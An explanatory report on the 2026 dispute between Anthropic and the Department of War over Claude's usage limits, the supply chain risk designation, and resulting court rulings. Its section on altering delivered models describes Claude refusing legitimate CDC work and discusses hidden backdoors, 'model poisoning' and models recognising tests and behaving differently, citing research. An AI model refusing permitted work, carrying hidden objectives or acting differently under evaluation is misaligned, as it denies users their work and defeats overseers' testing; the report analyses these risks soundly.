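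The court stopped the agencies instead. Federal law lets an agency impose sanctions only as "authorized by law", and the judge held that the law didn't authorize carrying out a retaliatory directive. The agencies called their actions "internal IT housekeeping", but they had announced that they were following the President. That defense would be good for an agency that had compared several models and switched to a better one. The judge ruled against nine agencies. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on this claim because the record didn't show that they had made a final decision.

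### The Defense Production Act

Instead of excluding a vendor, the government can compel it to fill defense orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The President can require a company to put these orders ahead of its other business, and can also direct materials, services and facilities to national defense. The Department of Defense uses the first power on roughly 300,000 orders a year. A supplier generally has to accept such an order and place matching priority orders with its own suppliers, so the obligation extends down the supply chain. Willfully refusing is a crime. These powers expire unless Congress renews them.

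If Anthropic sold a model commercially, the government could plausibly demand that the military get access first. The act covers products and services broadly, though software is not an obvious fit for a law about factories and raw materials.

The demand Hegseth threatened in February, for Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, is more doubtful. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A developer would say its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that a company can't use its terms of sale to decide which military operations to support, or that the act's power to direct resources is broader than its power to set priorities. The government has rarely used that broader power since the Cold War, so there is little precedent either way.

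An order to retrain the model would be the hardest to defend. A company can reject an order for something it does not supply, and a version of Claude trained to accept tasks that the existing version refuses may well count as a new product. The order would also face a free speech objection. Industry Trade Associations argued that the Department was already compelling Anthropic "to alter its expressive product", and that argument would be stronger against a direct order. If the act did not cover retraining, the President would have trouble relying on inherent powers, because the Supreme Court rejected that approach in 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

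The California court thought the threat undermined the designation, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. The two positions can be consistent, since a military that depends on a product has more reason to worry about its maker. But they are hard to reconcile if the fear is sabotage, because it would be unwise to force a company that might secretly corrupt its model to work on a military system.

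### One refusal, tool by tool

Tolk, the invented translation company, won't drop its rule that a human linguist must check a translation before anyone uses it to select a target. Suppose Tolk supplies the integrator Brandt and also has a direct contract to translate captured documents for the same command. The contract ends on September 30, with an option for another year. On June 1, Tolk refuses the command's new term.

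| Tool | What it would achieve | How fast | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the contract end | Tolk loses its direct work. Brandt's program stays the same. | September 30 | Low, unless officials are punishing Tolk's speech |
| Terminate for convenience | The same result, but the command pays Tolk's termination costs. | Days | Low, mostly a dispute over money |
| Require the term in new contracts | Tolk must accept or lose future work. Brandt may need another model when its contract comes up. | Months | Low to moderate, since a bidder could say the term breaks commercial practice |
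| Drop Tolk from catalogs and cloud approvals | Other agencies find Tolk harder to buy. Brandt may have to change any cloud product that depends on Tolk's service. | About 30 days for a catalog, possibly less for an approval | Low for a catalog, high for an approval without a security reason |
| Revoke Tolk's clearance | Tolk's staff leave classified projects, but the model can keep running. | Weeks or months | Moderate, because the reason is weak but courts seldom intervene |
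| Debar Tolk | All agencies stop giving Tolk new contracts, and contractors stop giving it most new subcontracts. | Immediately on proposal, months for a decision | High, because Tolk broke no promise |
| Use the Defense Production Act | Tolk must keep supplying the model, perhaps without its rule. | Days to issue an order, longer if Tolk sues | Moderate for the existing model, high for removing the rule |

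The command would probably do best to let Tolk's contract end, put the new term in the next competition and ask Brandt what a different model would cost. That would take months, during which Tolk's model would stay in the intercept program. If officials only object to the linguist rule, they can accept the delay, because they know about the rule and can assign a linguist. If they believe Tolk might tamper with the next version, they need to act faster, although they could refuse to install that version while Brandt looked for a replacement.

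### Products inside other products

The government's best reason for going beyond these tools is that it often doesn't know where a model is being used. The command has one contract with Brandt, but the Department has thousands of contractors, and many could be using the same model. Officials would have to find each one that does, negotiate a change and perhaps pay for it. With a supply chain designation, they can exclude the model from a whole class of purchases at once. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the risk included contractors integrating Claude into the Department's systems.

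The Justice Department weakened this argument in the California case. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said the Department of War could separately tell contractors not to use Claude even as a coding tool, a use the Section 3252 designation did not cover. If so, the Department of War has some ordinary way to control what contractors use, though it might still be slow and expensive. If officials put the same ban in every contract, the developer could call it a de facto debarment.

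Anthropic's supporters, who opposed the designation, gave some of the best evidence that the problem is real. Industry Trade Associations said that replacing Claude was harder than swapping one vendor for another, because companies use it throughout building and testing software. ACT | The App Association's *Brief of Amicus Curiae of the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT)* (2026) described a two-person startup that had used Claude to write all the testing software for a logistics product it sold to a defense contractor. Another developer relied on more than 800 open-source packages for its product and could not tell which of them Claude had helped write.

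But a designation does not solve that problem either. Officials can order contractors to remove Claude-written code, but ACT | The App Association said no tool exists to find it. Officials also have less reason to want that code removed. Finished code can contain a flaw, which reviewers can look for as they would in code written by a person, but it can't refuse an order or change when Anthropic releases a new model. The case for a power beyond the ordinary tools is therefore strongest for products that run the model itself, such as Brandt's, and contractors are more likely to know about those.

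The Department may now have less reason to try ordinary tools first. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the September ruling had turned FASCSA into a potentially coercive tool in federal procurement. A developer that refuses a term could already lose the contract, and now the agency might also exclude it from other companies' contracts.

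## How Anthropic was designated and removed

### Claude in the military before the dispute

US intelligence and defense agencies started using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later built Claude Gov, partly because the commercial model might refuse to handle classified material, and the Department of Defense was using it by March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would pick a target and launch the weapon. Mongan and colleagues, Anthropic's lawyers, wrote that as far as the company knows, the Department did not object to these limits at the time.

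The relationship grew quickly in 2025. The cloud security approvals came in June, the agreement worth up to $200 million in July, and a deal with the General Services Administration to supply Claude to all three branches of government in August. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had also given Anthropic its Top Secret facility clearance while the two restrictions were in place. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic in its records before March 2, 2026.

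The government later pointed to a problem from 2025, when the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix this, and the California court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned that Anthropic's restrictions had blocked government users' tasks more than once.

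### The talks over "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in September 2025, when Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow the Department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December 4 to March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Department's chief negotiator.

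Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough, and a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. On surveillance, Amodei worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and he argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do with huge amounts of personal data. On January 15 he told Michael that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models and were "not second-guessing" the Department's expertise in running operations.

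That describes the weapons restriction better than the surveillance one. A manufacturer is well placed to warn that its product isn't ready for a particular use. But Congress and the courts normally decide whether surveillance law is adequate, and Anthropic's technical knowledge gave it less authority on that question. The company could still decline to sell its product for surveillance.

The Department held that the law and the military chain of command should decide how the military uses its tools, with no further limits from a vendor. In the January memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms for all AI contracts, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". He also said publicly that the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". A practical argument for this position is that officers would otherwise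 have to interpret a phrase like "mass surveillance", perhaps in the middle of an operation, and the vendor might interpret it differently.

Amodei replied that he knew of no operation the restrictions had obstructed. Mongan and colleagues added that Hegseth had never said he intended to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the restrictions had little practical effect on the Department, and the two sides were mostly arguing about who gets to set them.

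Both sides also argued in public. In a long essay in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the use of AI for repression within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Journalists reported on the negotiations through unnamed sources, and both Amodei and Michael complained in their emails about the "noise".

### The ultimatum and the two posts

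Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". The government did not dispute her account. Hegseth did not call the models unsafe or insecure, but he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with other agencies and the Department's partners, or might instead use the Defense Production Act against it.

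Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei wrote in a public statement that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could do safely, and that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand.

President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, about an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department and other agencies that used it six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution.

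A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order on X. He directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with the company, effective immediately. He wrote that Anthropic's real aim was "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He called the decision final and said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months while the Department moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

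Hegseth's order was hard to carry out as written. The Department got Claude Gov through platforms run by military contractors. If those contractors had stopped all business with Anthropic that evening, they could have cut off the service that Hegseth wanted to keep for another six months.

### The Michael memorandum

When Hegseth announced the designation, the Department had not yet written the documents the law requires. On Monday, March 2, Michael finished a four-page memorandum on the risks of using Anthropic. The next day the Department's acquisition chief and chief information officer recommended the designation, and Hegseth signed determinations under both Section 3252 and Section 4713.

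The Department's rules for Section 3252 assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. He knew the company's positions well but had an obvious interest in the outcome. On March 4 he was still trying to close a deal with the company he had just called "a hostile party".

In the memorandum, Michael described a risk that had grown in stages. It started as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law. It rose again when the company asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain", and again when the company turned to the press. It rose a final time when, during active military operations, Anthropic's leaders questioned a use of Claude that Michael considered clearly permitted by the company's contract with a prime contractor.

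Michael also gave technical reasons. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic answered that it has no access to a model after delivery and that a delivered model does not change by itself.

The memorandum's most serious charge about Anthropic's intentions was that the company wanted an "operational veto." Michael argued that Anthropic was trying to give itself a veto over military operations by putting restrictive terms in its contracts. He later said in a sworn declaration that, at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions.

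Heck swore that Anthropic had never sought a role in approving operations. The company had offered a clause stating that its license did not confer "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a commentary that strongly favors Anthropic, reproduces the clause and Michael's reply. Michael wrote that Heck had attended only 20 minutes of four months of talks, and that 15 people had heard Amodei offer to consider waiving a restriction if a missile strike was about to kill millions of Americans.

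Both accounts could be mostly true. An offer to make exceptions is a concession from Anthropic's side, but to a commander with minutes to act it means asking a company for permission. The proposed clause does not entirely remove this problem, because it disclaims a veto over decisions but keeps the two restrictions on the product. But the Department would have needed to call only about uses those restrictions covered, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them if the Department didn't call.

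At the appeals court hearing in May, the government added a different version of the argument. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle told the judges the software might contain "red line" restrictions the government did not know about. If so, how Anthropic had trained the model would matter more than the contract.

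The questioning of a military operation is harder to assess because little about it is public. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had raised the matter with a company that supplies the Department with operational software. According to press reports in the court record, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

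Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before February 27 that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. The California court noted that the record does not show whether the executive had doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else, and that Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use. The D.C. Circuit treated the episode as a dispute over whether Anthropic's restrictions covered the operation, which left the Department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Such a question could reasonably worry a customer even if the vendor meant nothing by it, but Amodei's assurance, which came before the memorandum, should have reduced that worry.

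Michael's complaint about the press is the weakest security argument in the memorandum, since arguing with a customer in public does not make a company more likely to tamper with its software. Officials had also talked to reporters during the negotiations. In court, the Department added that Anthropic's foreign employees posed a risk. Anthropic replied that its competitors employ foreigners too, and the Department said it trusted those companies' leaders more.

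The appeal judges disagreed about how much Anthropic's motives mattered. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by Anthropic, despite Michael's efforts to show it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, focused more on the models the Department would need in three months, which he expected to be "totally different" from the current ones.

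### The formal designations

On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". He said the Department needed only one more change to the draft contract, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". This small change may have mattered to both sides, because the first phrase could mean that the law must expressly allow a use, while the second could mean only that the use must not break the law.

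About 17 minutes after that email, the news site The Information published an internal memo that Amodei had written on February 27, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. In it he dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's new deal with the Department as "safety theater", and said the Department disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported President Trump. Amodei soon apologized for the memo, in which he also called OpenAI's staff "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*).

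Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth later that day, both dated March 3. If he signed the determinations on that date, the leaked memo cannot have led to them, although it could have affected when the Department sent the letters.

One letter gave notice of the Section 3252 designation. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that this designation covered all Anthropic products that fit the statute, not just Claude, and all purchases under the Department's supply chain risk rules for national security systems. The other letter invoked Section 4713 and every exclusion that statute allows, for all covered purchases and products, but gave no facts to support the designation. Anthropic first saw the Michael memorandum on March 19, after it had sued. The company sent the Department a response, but on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider.

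The Department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products. The California court dates the order March 5, while Anthropic's brief and the appeals court's opinion date it March 6. The Department's offices had 180 days to stop using the products and take Anthropic off their lists of approved products and vendors. Contractors had the same deadline.

The announcements and the formal documents covered different things:

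| Measure | Who had to act | What they had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| President's post, February 27 | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Every company doing business with the military | All commercial activity with Anthropic |
| Section 3252 determination, March 3 | Officials and contractors on purchases for national security systems | Buying Anthropic's products directly or through subcontracts |
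| Section 4713 determination, March 3 | Officials and contractors on the Department's purchases of nearly any information technology | The same, and by the government's account any use of the products in Department work |
| Removal order, March 5 or 6 | The Department's offices and its contractors | Using the products on Department systems or contracts |

The Justice Department later confirmed in court that contractors could keep using Claude outside their work for the Department of War, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Hegseth did not withdraw his post when he signed the narrower documents, so in early March contractors had to decide whether to follow the post or the documents.

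### What agencies and customers did

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of the President's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access that day, and the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that the agency would end all use of Anthropic's products. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a pending request to use Claude and called its use "strictly prohibited". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced his department's ban on March 2, and Anthropic's models were gone from its systems by the end of the week. The health department told its staff to work out which projects depended on Claude and what could replace it. Other agencies blocked Claude with firewalls or suspended access until they received more guidance.

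These agencies had no part in the argument over weapons, and most of them acted before the Department finished any formal determination. The emails and alerts in the court record mostly refer to the President's instruction.

Defense and civilian contractors began to review how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express what it described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and investors raised similar concerns. The four technology trade associations that supported Anthropic in court reported that some companies had ended contracts or frozen partnerships without clear guidance on what the rules required.

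Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the Department, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". It made these forecasts while asking a court for help, and they assume it could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors. That did not happen, so the forecasts don't show what Anthropic actually lost. The loss of the $200 million agreement is more certain because the Department canceled it, but that sum was a maximum, not guaranteed income.

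Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9, and the California court blocked the two directives and the Section 3252 designation on March 26. The government removed the supply chain risk labels covered by that ruling and allowed its employees and contractors to use Claude again, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the Section 4713 designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military's AI supply during a war. Anthropic could still work with civilian agencies, as MeriTalk noted.

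### Mythos

At about the same time, the government became interested in Mythos, a new Anthropic model. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, a program to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies on the model, and it later gave government partners access. It also offered national security customers free help securing critical software.

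On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed ways to work together on Mythos. According to press reports cited by the California court, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model. The National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had reportedly begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier.

The NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense, was reportedly starting to use a new Anthropic model while the rest of the Department was removing the old ones. The Section 4713 designation was in force at the time and covered all of Anthropic's products.

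The California court thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, and noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain it. One possible explanation is that a model that looks for software flaws under expert supervision is less dangerous than one that helps commanders during an operation, because experts can check each flaw it reports. The government may also have had few alternatives if Mythos was better than its competitors. But these explanations fit a selective restriction better than a designation covering all of the company's products.

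### Replacing Claude

The Department had other suppliers from the start. Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to provide models for GenAI.mil, and OpenAI announced a further agreement with the Department on the day of the two posts. In June the Department was testing models from all three as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

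Meanwhile the military kept using Claude, including during the war with Iran. In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with an American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, but that such use would not have violated either of the company's two restrictions.

The 180 days ran out at the beginning of September, before the work was finished. On September 11, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were fast-tracking the move and starting to deploy advanced models adapted for military use. In the autumn, the Department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, summarized the BBC's October 5 report and explained that the Department had missed its late-August target because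 Claude was part of several systems, including Maven Smart System, a Palantir data platform on which Claude had helped sort and analyze intelligence.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the platform in question, so he had good reason to reassure his customer. The Department has published nothing that would let outsiders compare the new models' work with Claude's.

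The Department had justified the designation as urgent, but replacing Claude in its classified systems still took about seven months. It might have taken longer without the designation. The Department's defenders could argue that the designation was also meant to stop contractors from building Claude into anything new, which it could do right away.

In its October 13 request for a rehearing, Anthropic complained that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, based on the court's record in similar cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). If Anthropic eventually wins, defense contractors could use Claude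 in their work for the Department again, unless their contracts forbid it.

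## Whether an AI supplier can disable or alter a model it has delivered

Emil Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and the Department raised other technical fears as well. A supplier might switch off a model in use, change it while it is running, deliver an altered next version, or have already trained the current version to refuse certain tasks. Each of these would require a different kind of access.

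### Where the model runs

A large language model is a huge file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto powerful computers and runs software that sends users' prompts to the model and returns its answers. Whoever controls those computers can stop the model or replace it.

If a model runs on the supplier's own servers, customers send their prompts over the internet, and the supplier can block a request or close an account. If a commercial cloud provider hosts a copy instead, what the supplier can see or do depends on its arrangement with the provider. An isolated classified network has no connection to the public internet, so the supplier can't reach a model there unless the government lets its staff in.

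In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new commercial models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic withdrew both models for all users (Hale 2026, *'Way out of line'*), probably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. The government later lifted the restrictions (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*). A supplier could cut off access in the same way to pressure a commercial customer.

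The table shows what a supplier could normally do in each setting.

| | Supplier's own servers | Commercial cloud | Isolated classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a model in use | Yes, at once | Usually only if the cloud provider acts | Only with help from inside the network |
| Change a model in use | Yes, perhaps without telling customers | Usually only if the cloud provider installs a replacement | Only with help from inside the network |
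| Deliver an altered next version | Yes, and the supplier chooses when to switch | Yes, but the provider or customer may test it first | Yes, but the government decides whether to install it |
| Rely on refusals already trained into the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Switching off a model in use

Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Its lawyers, Mongan and colleagues, wrote that after deployment the company can't access the model or operate the systems that monitor it.

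The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a more limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, this monitor can't affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

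Most of this evidence comes from sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the Department and its contractors ran the systems and could have pointed to a remote connection if one existed. In the California case, the Department offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model.

Mongan and colleagues limited their claim to "existing arrangements" in classified environments. If the Department bought access to a model on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could cut off that access. The company could also stop sending engineers or refuse to renew a cloud provider's license. Either step could disrupt the military's work over weeks or months, but neither would stop a model in the middle of an operation.

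### Changing a model in use

The weights of a deployed Claude model do not change in response to prompts, so Michael's warning about "drift" does not apply. Anthropic also can't patch the model as a software company would patch an ordinary program. To change the weights, Anthropic has to train a new model, and someone with access to the Department's systems has to install it.

A language model can keep working after delivery without any contact with its developer. Kaspersky's antivirus software, by contrast, had to fetch updates from the company regularly because new viruses appear every day.

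A static model can still become less useful. If it finished training before an enemy introduced a new weapon, it may give wrong answers about reports of that weapon. Whoever runs the surrounding software can also change the model's instructions or the tools it may use, which will change its answers. For the Department's models, that would be the Department, a cloud provider or a contractor such as Palantir.

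### An altered next version

A supplier can alter the next version of a model before delivering it, without access to the customer's network. Isolating the network therefore offers much less protection against this than against remote interference. The government can refuse to install a new version, but if it installs one, it also installs any changes the supplier made.

The Department's main protection is that it and outside cloud providers test a new version before approving it. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with set standards and human responses. Anthropic answers questions and receives feedback, but does not run or supervise the tests.

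If the Department distrusts a new version, it can keep the old one, but perhaps not for long. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by saying that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that kept its 2026 models while its opponents moved to newer ones would be at a real disadvantage, but delaying an update by several weeks for more testing would usually do much less harm.

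The Department already knew that it could become dependent on vendors for upgrades. In August 2025 it published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. One aim, according to Business Law Today, was to obtain the rights to modify and upgrade those systems with or without the contractor. These rights would be most useful if the Department also had the model's weights and people who knew how to retrain it. Even then, it could adapt the version it had but would probably struggle to match the developer's next one.

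### Refusals already trained into the model

A supplier can also limit a model's use by training it, before delivery, to refuse certain requests. These refusals are built into the weights, so they work the same way on an isolated network as on the supplier's servers.

Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a written constitution whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way might refuse some surveillance tasks even if the contract allowed them.

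The best-documented refusals of government requests occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude. The California court did not describe the prompts, but a general safety rule may have blocked legitimate work, because questions about dangerous diseases can closely resemble questions about biological weapons.

During the contract talks, Anthropic told the Department that the problem was "now almost resolved". The court found no sign that the agency thought the company had acted maliciously or even negligently.

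The incident supports the Department in one respect, because a government user with a lawful purpose could not get the model to do the work. A military officer in the same position might have only minutes to find another tool, but would know that the model had refused. The incident also did not involve Claude Gov. A customer can find such refusals by trying the intended tasks before deployment, and then ask for changes or choose another model.

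### How the Department's concern changed

Michael discussed both live interference and altered updates in his March 2 memorandum, but gave more weight to live interference. On March 17, he told the California court in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to "alter or even shut off" the Department's use of Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates.

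By the summer, government lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior" of a future version to suit its moral and policy views. They said real-time access to deployed models was not the Department's "true concern".

The Department acted on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation before dropping it, though its own engineers or cloud providers could probably have checked within a day whether Anthropic had remote access. A government agency should drop a claim that turns out to be wrong, and the concern about updates predated the court case.

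The change also weakened the link between the danger and the contract dispute. A promise to allow all lawful uses would not stop Anthropic if it were willing to corrupt a model in secret. A better contract might help with an open refusal, because the Department could demand a version that performed the task.

Michael also said the Department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended changes. In the California case, the government did not claim that the audit had found any.

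### What testing can miss

The Department argued that AI technology is so "opaque" that a supplier could introduce a hard-to-detect vulnerability. The Department's strongest technical point is that nobody can read a model's weights and list everything the model will do. Engineers can review ordinary software line by line, although they often miss flaws. A model has billions of weights, and its developers usually learn how it behaves by testing it.

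Suppose Tolk, the invented translation company, delivered a new version that mistranslated one phrase in one rare dialect. The command's testers could try thousands of ordinary messages without noticing the error. They would notice almost immediately if the model refused every message about targeting. Testing is therefore much better at finding broad changes than at finding behavior that appears only in rare circumstances.

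Research, including some of Anthropic's own, supports the concern. In March 2025 the company published an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The Department's tests, as the California court described them, also relied on prompts.

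A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell a test from real use, though less reliably than people could. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers announced a tool for finding certain planted behaviors in open-weight models. The tool needs access to the weights, and because it doesn't catch every kind of planted behavior, a clean result can't prove that a model is safe.

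These studies show that hidden behavior is possible and sometimes hard to find, but they are not evidence that any supplier has planted it in a military model. Anthropic would also have difficulty sabotaging a particular operation, because it cannot see the Department's prompts. Very specific hidden behavior might never be triggered, and testers would be more likely to find behavior that was more general.

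The California court noted that the Department had not shown why its existing tests were inadequate. That criticism is fair, but even more testing can only lower the risk of hidden behavior, not rule it out.

### One supplier or all of them

The Department's other AI suppliers train models whose weights are just as hard to interpret. According to the California court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court added that many defense software vendors could try to slip an unwanted function into an update.

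The appeals judges discussed the same problem in May, asking whether the "black box" nature of Anthropic's systems justified the designation, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Bloomberg Government quoted Judge Gregory Katsas as saying the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". That is true of every large model, even if its developer does everything possible to help. Models make mistakes and can act against their developers' intentions, especially when they carry out long tasks with little supervision.

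The best argument for treating Anthropic differently is that a customer that can't fully inspect a product has to rely more on the people who made it. Suppliers with the same ability to corrupt an update may differ in their willingness to do it. Anthropic had shown that it would give up a large contract over its principles, and the Department could reasonably ask what else the company might do for them. Lawfare thought the designation had serious legal problems but accepted that Claude raised "vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view.

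But an open refusal is weak evidence of secret sabotage, as Anthropic's lawyers argued. Concealed changes to a model, or false answers to the Department's testers, would have been much stronger evidence of a risk of poisoned updates.

Replacing Claude also does little about the risks that all these models share. The Department has to install new versions from other developers too, and a disloyal employee or a foreign intelligence service could tamper with any of them. The Department could reduce those risks by keeping the previous version ready, running important tasks through two suppliers' models and comparing the results, or requiring developers to let government experts examine the weights. All of these take time and money, and some developers might resist giving outsiders access to their weights.

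Excluding a supplier is more effective against trained refusals, because developers choose different rules for their models. But the Department could instead test each model on the tasks it needs done and reject only the models that fail. A version of Claude that passed a test for translating documents might still be unsuitable for choosing targets.

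## The California ruling that the designation was unlawful

Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, heard Anthropic's California case. It covered three government actions: President Trump's post ordering every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth's post later that day, and the Section 3252 designation. She could not review the Section 4713 designation because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit hear those cases.

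### The March injunction

Lin first ruled on March 26, 2026, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the government from carrying out any of the three actions while the case continued. It neither required the Department to use Claude nor stopped it from switching to other developers. Lin delayed the order for seven days. The government did not seek an emergency stay, but it appealed on April 2. In her opinion, quoted in JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* (2026), she called punishing Anthropic for publicizing the dispute "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April she refused to halt her case during the appeal, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026).

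### Five claims and their results

In June both sides asked for summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial when nobody disputes the important facts. Lin held a hearing on July 30. She began by saying that the government's evidence had not improved since March and might have gotten worse, according to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live account of the hearing. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued her 59-page judgment on Anthropic's five claims.

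| Claim | What it challenged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech (First Amendment) | All three actions | Anthropic won |
| No notice or chance to respond (Fifth Amendment) | All three actions | Anthropic won |
| Unlawful and unreasoned decisions (Administrative Procedure Act) | Hegseth's post and the designation | Anthropic won |
| Sanctions without legal authority (same act) | Steps by individual agencies | Anthropic won against nine agencies and lost against the rest |
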